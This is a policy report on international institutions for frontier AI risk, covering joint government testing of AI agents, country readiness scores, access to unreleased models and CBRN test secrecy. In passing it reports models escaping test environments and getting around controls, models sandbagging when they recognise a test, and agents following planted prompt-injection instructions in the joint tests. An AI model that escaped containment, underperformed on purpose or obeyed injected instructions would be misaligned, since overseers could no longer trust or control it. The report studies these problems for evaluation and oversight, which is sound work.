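# Gaps in International Institutions for Frontier AI Risk: Joint Testing, Control of Risk Sources and Emergency Halts

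## The three gaps and the institutions that exist

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, general-purpose or specialised, together with the agents built on them. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no minimum size or amount of training computation for frontier models, so a model can drop out of the category because better ones have appeared.

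A few companies build these models, and the power to inspect or restrict them lies mostly with the governments of the few countries where those companies operate, but the harm can occur in any country. Suppose a company in one country trains a model that is good at finding software flaws, and publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so that anyone can download and run it. A criminal group in another country uses its copy to break into the records of a hospital in a third. The hospital's government has no authority over the developer, the developer's government may have no law against the release, and nobody can recall the copies. If the company had instead kept the weights and sold access over the internet, it could close the attackers' account, but the hospital's government could only ask the company or the company's government to act.

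*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a country's own rules may fail to protect even its own residents, because people can use AI products from abroad and the damage from misuse and accidents can cross borders. It also raises the concern that states will regulate too little, since rapid AI development brings geopolitical advantage and a strict government might fall behind a lax one.

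An AI model can cause harm abroad even without an attacker. A test machine with an internet connection can reach a foreign server about as easily as a nearby one. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which badly configured test environments had let its models reach outside systems. In August OpenAI described an incident in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report cites both as evidence that models can cross the boundaries of a test.

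### The diagnosis of November 2025

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names three gaps in how countries deal with the largest of these risks.

The first gap is that "participation in international joint assessments of frontier risks is limited". In these assessments, bodies from several countries evaluate the same models using an agreed method. Only a small group of countries is exploring common standards and joint tests for the most sensitive subjects, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards.

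The second gap is that "institutional constraints on the sources of major risks are insufficient". A risk source is something a dangerous capability depends on or spreads through, such as chips, model weights, algorithms or skilled people. Technology crosses borders and rules differ between countries, so a capability that one country restricts can appear and cause harm in another.

The third gap is the lack of "rapidly activatable international mechanisms to halt dangerous R&D or block potentially malicious deployments". Governments would currently have to improvise a response if a training run went badly wrong.

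The report covers all this in a single paragraph with thin evidence. It cites a joint testing exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). The paragraph gives no evidence that a halt mechanism is missing. Still, that claim is easy to check, since one working mechanism would refute it, and the report's several-page survey of international bodies contains none.

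The remedies are just as brief. For assessment, the 2025 report proposes a monitoring mechanism open to all countries, with shared testing platforms, standard risk indicators and regular checks of what models can do. For risk sources, it calls for transparent international rules on computing power, data and open-source algorithms. For emergencies, it proposes that countries be able to suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or stop a deployment, all at short notice. An appendix matches these proposals with precedents from other fields. It pairs monitoring with the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification system, and emergency response with the committee that the World Health Organization convenes in a health crisis. It does not specify who would decide on a halt, what condition would trigger one, or how anyone would confirm that a laboratory had stopped.

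Both reports come from the AI Safety and Governance Program of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. China's premier, Li Qiang, addressed the opening of the 2026 summit, as Xinhua reported in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, lead the program together. The 2025 contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax and academics from Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chinese institutes and the conference's own staff did the drafting.

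The programme favours a system centred on the United Nations, with a platform mandated by the General Assembly and, in time, conventions that oblige states to comply. The 2025 report also criticises American policy, listing export controls alongside "technological blockades" as products of a zero-sum mindset. It calls for an orderly flow of algorithms, computing power and data to countries that are behind. This conflicts with the demand for tighter control of risk sources, because the resources are the same ones. A regime could in principle share them with some users and withhold them from others, but that would require deciding which users qualify, which the report does not attempt.

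The diagnosis does not seem to depend on the politics. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, had covered much of the same subject two years earlier. They listed eight functions that international institutions might perform for advanced AI and found existing efforts for only three: building consensus, setting standards, and controlling inputs, which a few states did through semiconductor export controls. They found little that would help countries implement standards or check compliance, and their list did not include an emergency halt.

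There are already many ideas for new AI institutions. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals and sorts them, along with their historical models, into seven types, one of which is stabilisation and emergency response. Proposals for enforcement bodies are especially common, and many call for some version of an atomic energy agency for AI. The review also cautions that such analogies understate how far states have moved towards non-binding agreements and adapting existing bodies.

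### Existing bodies, by function

The table lists the main international organisations relevant to frontier models. The last column marks whether each one can legally compel a developer to act or to stop.

| Function | Body | What it does | Legal authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Issued a preliminary report in July 2026 | No |
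| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report | Experts review the evidence on capabilities and risks | No |
| Testing | The Network | Government-backed institutes run joint tests and compare methods | No |
| Rule-making | European Union | The AI Act puts duties on makers of general-purpose models | Yes, for the EU market |
| Rule-making | Council of Europe | Treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No; it binds states that join |
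| Rule-making | OECD | AI principles | No |
| Rule-making | G7 | Hiroshima AI Process, a common framework | No |
| Rule-making | UNESCO | Recommendation on AI ethics | No |
| Rule-making | ISO and IEC | Technical standards | No, unless a law adopts them |
| Rule-making | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Forum for states; first met in Geneva in July 2026 | No |
| Rule-making | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states signed its founding agreement in July 2026 | None among its announced purposes |
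| Incident reporting | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Collects and sorts press reports | No |
| Emergency action | No dedicated body | – | – |

The only institution with an unqualified "yes" is a regional body. Individual states have their own laws, some of which apply to foreign companies, but no worldwide institution can give a developer an order. Much of the rest depends on voluntary commitments, such as those frontier developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit on safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions.

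The last row was still empty in mid-2026. In July, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for the "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", which suggests that they did not yet exist.

The incident row is weaker evidence than it looks. The OECD monitor relies on the press, so its totals follow media attention as well as events. The 2026 report uses the monitor's counts of incidents and hazards, which were about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The programme's previous report, a year earlier, used the same monitor and showed a rise from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. A different way of counting may well explain the discrepancy. But the gap between the two figures for 2024, which come from the same source and the same group of analysts, is a reason not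 to rely on either series to measure how fast harm is growing.

### What 24 countries have in place

In November 2026 the programme followed its diagnosis with a measurement. Zeng presented it at that year's Wuzhen Summit, according to the People's Daily in *开源开放 共建共享* (2026). The assessment looks at how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators in six dimensions:

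- institutions, meaning laws, regulators, standards and the money behind them
- the technical ability to test AI systems and limit what they can do
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks on developers
- watching for new risks and handling emergencies
- who answers for what when supply chains, agents and open models are involved
- cooperation with other countries, training and public participation

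The 22 indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers answered them from public material: laws, government gazettes, agency announcements, membership lists and companies' technical documents. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026. Enforcement, exercises and other actions count if they took place between 1 January 2024 and that date. The answers place each country in one of five tiers for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each tier has its own entry conditions rather than a points threshold, and the upper tiers mostly require some record of action as well as a written rule. A country in tier S or A has what the programme calls "relatively stable arrangements".

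The sample is not representative, and the programme does not claim that it is. It includes 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries (China and Brazil among them) and only three from the lower income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Countries were chosen partly based on how much public information was available. Those that publish little about AI governance probably have less of it, so the shares for the whole world are likely to be lower than the shares for these 24. However, relying on public documents tends to understate the shares, because a "no" means only that researchers found nothing in the sources they searched, and governments often keep emergency plans confidential.

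The countries do best on institutions. About two-thirds have relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half have them for taking part in international mechanisms. The shares are lower for the indicators on testing, reporting and responding.

At most nine of the countries, fewer than 40%, reach the upper tiers for red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses and ways to misuse it) and related safety audits. Even this count may overstate governments' own ability to test models, because the work of companies and universities counts. A country can enter tier A if its domestic institutions have published red-team results for specific models and evaluation results for whole systems or agents. A country with one developer and one university department doing this work could qualify even if none of its public officials knew how to test a model.

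For incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, the share is about a quarter, or roughly six countries. Tier A here requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and at least one published case since 2024 in which officials received or handled a specific incident. A country with a new law but no cases yet falls in tier B, which seems a fair way to separate a working system from an announced one. The conditions are looser for near misses, since a country can reach the top tier without requiring anyone to report them.

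Nine or ten countries, about 40%, have relatively stable arrangements for emergency response. To qualify, a country needs a plan that covers AI and has been tested in an exercise or used in a real incident. It also needs some arrangement for coordination between agencies, recovery or review afterwards.

Fewer than 30% of countries, at most seven, reach tier A for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. To reach it, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and have either an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI or a safety notice issued jointly with a foreign agency. The share for taking part in international mechanisms is higher, which suggests that countries join bodies and sign statements much more readily than they pass on warnings or hold exercises together.

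Only one of these four indicators, on notification and exercises, concerns what countries do with each other. A state can carry out red teaming, incident reporting and emergency response on its own, and 24 well-prepared states could still have no agreed way to stop a dangerous training run in one of them. The shares therefore relate only indirectly to the 2025 diagnosis, by indicating how many countries could contribute to a joint test or a coordinated halt if one were organised.

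Two other indicators relate more closely to the gaps on risk sources and halts. Fewer than 30% of the countries have relatively stable arrangements for governing training data, AI supply chains and open models, and that indicator does not cover exports of chips or weights. Only about a fifth, around five countries, have such arrangements for controlling deployment, which requires provisions for suspending or withdrawing a system and at least one actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024. Decisions by privacy, consumer and competition authorities count, so a country whose data-protection regulator blocked a chatbot over its handling of personal information would meet the second condition. The power to order a laboratory to abandon a training run is different, and the assessment does not measure it separately.

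It also excludes military AI from its scope, although the 2025 report included autonomous weapons and nuclear miscalculation among the major risks that its three gaps leave open. A defence ministry could train or deploy a frontier model with no outside scrutiny, and the shares above would stay the same.

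## How governments test frontier models together

The first of the three gaps is in joint assessment, and the Network has done most of the published work on it. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

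Joint tests could let a government rely on results from abroad, or let two governments check each other's work. Either use requires different testers to get about the same score for the same model, and so far the members have mostly studied how hard that is.

Government institutes have published three joint testing exercises. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 a larger group tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers nine languages besides English, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Who Can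 Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in all three exercises. In the second, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, while countries such as Canada and Kenya scored and analysed answers in their own languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from chat to AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The UK AI Security Institute published a summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

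### Choosing the risk and building the tasks

The organisers of the Singapore strand chose to test for fraud and data leakage because criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails and companies were starting to give AI assistants access to personal data. They picked two models to act as agents. Model A was larger, and its developer kept the weights private. Model B was smaller and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The report does not give the models' real names.

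Most of the tasks came from seven public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test tasks. Kenya wrote ten more, on scams such as phishing and impersonation. Some of the benchmarks were designed for chatbots, so the testers changed requests for instructions into requests for action. They also gave the agents imitation tools, so an agent could "transfer" stolen money without moving any. The imitation tools made the tests somewhat less realistic. For example, agents often used search terms that work on the real GitHub site, but the simulated GitHub search did not accept them.

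Each language version had 156 tasks of three types:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- In 38 the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a third party. This attack is called prompt injection.
- In 25 the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely. One example is posting a batch of draft tweets when one of them contains a password.

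The institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In its summary, UK AISI reports a dataset of about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, counting the same 156 tasks and 132 tools once in each of the nine languages, including English. A difference of two percentage points between two languages is about three tasks.

Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because tools are computer code and programmers in many countries write code partly in English. The institutes had to decide which names and messages to translate, and make the same change in every task and tool that used them. One Hindi task failed because an agent translated people's names into English while the tool looked for an exact match in Hindi. Canada's team saw the same problem in Telugu.

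### Running the agents and scoring them

Singapore ran the two agents on its testing software, Moonshot, once for each combination of model and language. It then sent the records to the other institutes with a scoring guide. Each record contained the task, the agent's stated reasoning, every use of a tool and the final answer. France and Korea also ran variations with other models and settings. But the main results all come from one laboratory, so they show how far scorers agree but not whether a second laboratory would have got the same behaviour from the agents.

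An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, and failed a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, and an agent with a 40% pass rate did not necessarily do harm in the other 60% of cases.

With that caveat, the two agents together passed about 40% of the English tasks. Model A did best in English, at about 57%, and Model B did best in French, at about 35%. Across all nine languages, Model A averaged about 46% and Model B about 23%. In the conversational tests of February 2025, some pass rates had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues take the drop as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, although they note that the models and topics had also changed.

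The clearest evidence on the effect of language comes from comparing the same task in two languages. In one of Kenya's tasks, the agent was told to pose as a phone company's customer service and get a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents tested refused in English but complied in Telugu. Korea's team matched 239 results for English tasks and their Korean translations. The agent passed only in English in 50 cases and only in Korean in nine. That difference is too large to be chance, though translation errors could explain part of it.

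Agents can also have a higher pass rate because they are less capable. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it, and both had higher pass rates than in English when the user was harmless. Canada's team thinks the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable.

Human scorers also disagreed with each other. Some tasks had no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. For Model A's English tasks, Canada, Korea and France report similar pass rates of 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%. For Model B's 25 harmless but risky tasks in English, however, Japan reports 28% and Australia 12%, a difference of only four tasks, apparently for the same runs.

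### AI models as judges

These records take people a long time to read, so evaluators increasingly use another AI model to score them. The organisers tried two judges, a large closed model (Model C) and a smaller open-weight one (Model D), and compared their verdicts with those of human scorers. Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet so that they would not sway the human scorers.

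Model C's judgments differed from the humans' in about 23% of cases on average, and Model D's in about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where a government with few fluent evaluators would most want help.

Some of the mistakes were basic, such as when the judges classified a plainly malicious request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In other cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. The first version described only ways to fail, so the organisers had to add descriptions of a pass. France's team then noticed that the judge had to identify the type of task, which the evaluators already knew, and wrote a version without that step.

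Evaluators cannot correct AI judges' scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors vary in direction. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, and in the Japanese institute's results the error changed direction within a single language. If a government set a pass mark of 50%, which none has done for these tasks, one agent would pass on English tasks with planted instructions using the institute's human scores (66%) but fail using an AI judge's (26%). On openly malicious tasks, the same agent would narrowly fail using the human scores (49%) but pass using the judge's (66%).

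It is unclear how general this is. Canada found that Model C disagreed with people only 4% of the time on planted-instruction tasks in Farsi. Japan's appendix uses its own labels for the models, so the two institutes may have used different judges. Either way, a government that wanted to rely on an AI judge would have to check it against people for each language and type of task.

### The cybersecurity strand

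The UK strand measured ability instead of safety. Institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent looks for a hidden string of text by solving a hacking puzzle. The sets were Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones.

The three institutes started with the same settings. Each agent could run commands and Python programs, and made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

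The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Most of the settings made little difference by comparison. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. An agent without its Python tool, for instance, could often run Python from the command line instead.

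Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped either. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself. More capable agents might make better use of the extra tokens, so the organisers recommend finding out before the real test begins at what point more tokens stop helping.

Temperature affected only one of the two models, but the report is inconsistent about which. In the statistical analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F did not, but the recommendations and UK AISI's summary state the reverse. The charts and the more detailed discussion support the statistical analysis.

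Repeated attempts showed that success depended partly on chance. On about half of the Intercode tasks (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 for Model F), the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leakage strand used only one run per task, so its results were more exposed to chance.

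Faults in the test environment caused some of the agents' failures. In its summary, UK AISI reports faults such as missing files or broken connections on a share of failed tasks that ranged from 13% for Model E to 40% for Model F. These figures come from a keyword search of the Intercode records, so they count failed attempts in which a fault appeared, whether or not it caused the failure. In at least one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and this clearly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

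These faults in the test machines may explain much of Model E's lead of 11 percentage points on Intercode. Leaving out the failed attempts that contained a fault would raise Model E to about 70% and Model F to about 68%, nearly eliminating the lead. This calculation is rough because the success rates and fault counts come from runs at different temperatures, and an agent could often have found a way around the fault.

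### From a score to a shared threshold

Two governments could agree to the same threshold and end up with different rules because they test models differently. Suppose they agree that a model needs extra safeguards once it can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. If one country uses Intercode and the other uses Cybench, Models E and F both reach the threshold in the first country and fall far short of it in the second. Even if both use Intercode, one might average the ten attempts while the other counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, and the second method will give higher scores. They might also differ on whether to repair faulty environments.

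Governments would therefore have to agree on a test protocol before they could agree on a score. The protocol would need to specify at least the version of the tasks, the tools and token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and how to handle faults. Any score that might one day trigger an emergency halt would also need an agreed protocol.

Testing every model with identical settings can be unfair, because instructions that suit one model may work poorly with another, and the test then understates what the second model can do. For a dangerous capability, understating is a worse mistake than overstating, because people who misuse a model will keep adjusting their approach until it works. Instead of fixing the settings, a protocol could fix how much effort testers put into getting the best performance out of each model, though this is harder to specify and harder for another institute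 to check.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the third exercise as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". The exercise did not try to apply a threshold, and none of the institutes certified a new frontier model or used the results to decide on a release. An outside regulator could not act on the findings because the models are anonymous. The exercise also excluded CBRN capabilities, for which institutes have security reasons to keep test material closed. It provides good evidence about what goes wrong in a joint test but very little about how dangerous any particular model was.

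### A new name, and guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new focus on evaluation science to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became coordinator. Members have different reasons for taking part. NIST lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" among the US aims.

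The practical change was smaller than the new name suggests, since the third exercise had already prioritised methods over results. But the members' description of their purpose shifted towards helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for before running it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, give the uncertainty in their results and consider different languages. The members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it.

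The first full guidance came in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), issued under the initials of the Network's new name, addresses several problems that the third exercise had run into:

- Evaluators should use the same scoring criteria for every model they compare. The instructions and settings given to the models may differ if the aim is to find out the most that each can do.
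- They should check an AI judge against human scores on a representative sample, and consider using several judges.
- They should adjust prompts and settings on one part of the test data and report results only from another part. Otherwise they may end up tuning the model to the test.
- They should record the model version, the settings and the company that served the model, because the same model can perform differently on different providers' computers.
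- They should read the records of failed runs, look for faults and cheating, and report any signs that the model recognised it was in a test. In the third exercise, some agents had remarked that they were in a simulation.

A laboratory that followed this sensible advice would avoid many of the mistakes described above. But the guidance is not yet a protocol for a threshold, because it is voluntary, does not prescribe a common set of tests, and does not cover how to interpret results. It deals mainly with automated tests in which a model answers questions. It does not cover tests of agents, although according to the guidance much of the advice also applies to them. It also leaves out red teaming and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, which are important for judging CBRN and cyber risks. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice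 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

The Network as a whole does not seem to have run another exercise since then. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none published after July 2025. In June 2026 two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), reported their own joint test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, with no attacker involved. They chose the subject because the third exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to steal it, and that people and AI judges did not always agree on what counted as a leak. They also wanted more realistic tasks and tools than those used in 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

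## Who takes part in joint assessment and who is left out

Countries take part in assessing frontier AI at four levels. The least demanding is reading an assessment that experts have written for governments in general. The second is helping to design tests by writing tasks, translating them or scoring answers. The third is running tests on a released model, which requires computers, software and trained staff but little permission, since anyone can download an open-weight model and testers can usually buy access to a closed one. The most demanding is examining an unreleased model with deep access, which normally only its developer can provide.

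Deep access lets testers do more than send the model questions. They might get a version without safeguards, which lets them tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to. They might also see the model's internal activity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, writes in its *Preliminary Report* that researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model is being honest, but outsiders need deeper access to do this with a closed model. The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested for dangerous abilities and do worse on purpose. A tester who sees only the answers would have trouble noticing this.

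Testing before release also gives a government more options. A bad result can still delay the launch or lead the developer to add safeguards.

### Where countries stood in late 2026

The table gives the most demanding level that each country or group has publicly reached in joint or shared work.

| Country or group | Level reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Examining unreleased models | American developers give their government early access |
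| United Kingdom | Examining unreleased models | Developers' consent, which a White House request interrupted in autumn 2026 |
| Australia, European Union, France, Singapore, South Korea | Running tests on released models | Joint exercise of July 2025 |
| Canada, Japan, Kenya | Designing, translating or scoring tests | Joint exercises of 2025 |
| China | Contributing to and reading shared assessments | Two experts on the UN panel; not in the Network |
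| India, Brazil, Nigeria and 17 other countries outside the Network | Contributing to and reading shared assessments | At least one expert on the UN panel |
| Most other states | Reading shared assessments | UN reports are open to all |

Some of these countries can do more testing at home than the table shows. For example, Chinese and American laboratories can download and test open-weight models from each other's countries without having to tell each other what they find.

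The United States has the most access to unreleased models but has done little of the joint testing. It took part in the November 2024 pilot, but the published participants in the third exercise are the Network's other nine members. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* seems to contradict this by referring to participants from "10 countries", but it covers two exercises together and does not name the countries. Even a full turnout would have been nine countries and the European Union, so the figure may simply be the Network's total membership. The list of participants is better evidence.

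American officials still have a large influence on how the Network tests, because a country can shape the rules of a joint test without running one. CAISI, the US institute, hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST says the consensus reached there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. UK AISI notes that the Network's July 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document about automated evaluations.

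China is the most important country missing from the Network. The UN panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. If the Network agreed on a threshold for dangerous capabilities now, the Chinese government would have had no part in choosing the test.

Most other countries would need more than an invitation to take part. The panel finds that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It also cites a UN trade and development agency figure showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, have no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Countries without a large laboratory can still make useful contributions. Kenya's task about a fraudulent mobile-money message exposed a difference between English and Telugu, and covered a type of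 scam that testers elsewhere might not have thought to include.

### How governments get to see unreleased models

Access to an unreleased model usually depends on the developer's consent, and a developer can grant access to private organisations before governments. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most governments could not examine the model, but Mozilla used it to harden the Firefox browser, by its own account, which the UN panel's report cites.

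The US government has since made early access more regular. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities by early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

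It is debatable how voluntary this is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own non-American employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching the models off worldwide. According to the Kurdish news network Rudaw, the order followed a report that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic disputed. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

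OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a group of "trusted partners". According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the company limited the preview at the government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right about the incentives, since a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows that the government can take a model off the market within days. But the order against Anthropic followed a specific claim about its safeguards, so it does not show that the government would punish a company just for declining a test. Outsiders also cannot judge how demanding the tests are, because the administration has refused to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI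 Testing Framework*, 2026).

An order that bars foreign nationals from a model would also seem to bar a foreign government's testers, unless the department made an exception. A national order can therefore block testing that the developer is willing to allow. The British institute had a similar problem that autumn, although Washington only made a request.

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Its stated reason was that "they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. President Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, as the Russian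 newspaper Kommersant reported in October. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

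Even a rule that the UK institute must wait for the US government to finish testing could have delayed British testing until the day of release, if the US government used the full 30 days in the June order. The institute is one of the most experienced in the world and its government is a close American ally, yet its access now depends on both the companies' consent and the US government's tolerance. A less favoured government that built an equally good institute would have no obvious way to get the same access. It could pass a law requiring developers to submit models sold in its market, as the European Union has begun to do, but that works only if developers do not want to lose that market.

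### Why CBRN tests are hardest to share

Tests for CBRN abilities cause the most difficulty, partly because the test questions can be hazardous. To test well whether a model could guide an amateur through the hardest stages of making a toxin, an institute needs to ask about those stages and give its scorers the correct answers. Together, the questions and answers amount to part of a manual. If the institute shares them with nine others, the material is only as safe as it is at the least secure of the ten.

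Evaluators also need to know at which stages real groups have failed. Some of the best information comes from intelligence agencies, which classify it because it could reveal how they obtained it. An evaluator with a security clearance might be unable to explain to a foreign colleague why a question is in the test, let alone why it should count for more than another.

Publishing results can also be dangerous, because an attacker can learn from them which model gives good help with a particular task. If the model is closed, the institute can tell the developer first and publish once the developer has fixed the problem, but a fix to an open-weight model does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Detailed results could also reveal weaknesses in a country's own defences, for example if the testers assumed that a supplier's checks would miss a suspicious order.

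The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", as UK AISI summarises it. Under this approach, evaluators state clearly what a test was for and how they carried it out, but withhold CBRN and cyber datasets and what they have learned about getting past safeguards. Withholding test questions also helps keep later results valid, because developers may train future models on published questions, and a high score could then reflect memory instead of ability.

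Others put more weight on letting outsiders judge the work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories ask that these evaluators have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, their findings, and the nature and terms of their access. They also ask companies to bring in several evaluating organisations and let them report where they disagree.

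Both positions hold that evaluators should publish their methods, but they differ over whether anyone else can repeat the test. If an institute reports that a model answered 60% of its secret biology questions correctly, a reader can see how the institute ran the test but not whether the questions were hard, relevant or correctly marked. A government that trusts the institute may accept the result, but one that suspects it of helping its own country's companies will not.

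Two methods could narrow the gap without publishing the questions. A second institute with cleared staff could rerun the same secret test, which would catch mistakes but would persuade only those who trust at least one of the two institutes. Or two institutes could write separate secret tests to a common specification and run both on the same models. If the results agreed, outsiders would have some reason to believe them, because neither institute could have adjusted its questions to match the other's. In principle, this could work even between rivals, but they would have to agree on the specification, and one detailed enough to be useful would reveal some of what each side considers dangerous. The Network's third exercise left out CBRN, so it does not show whether either method would work.

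### The two shared scientific assessments

Countries that cannot test models themselves mostly rely on two bodies that review the evidence, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel that followed it in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

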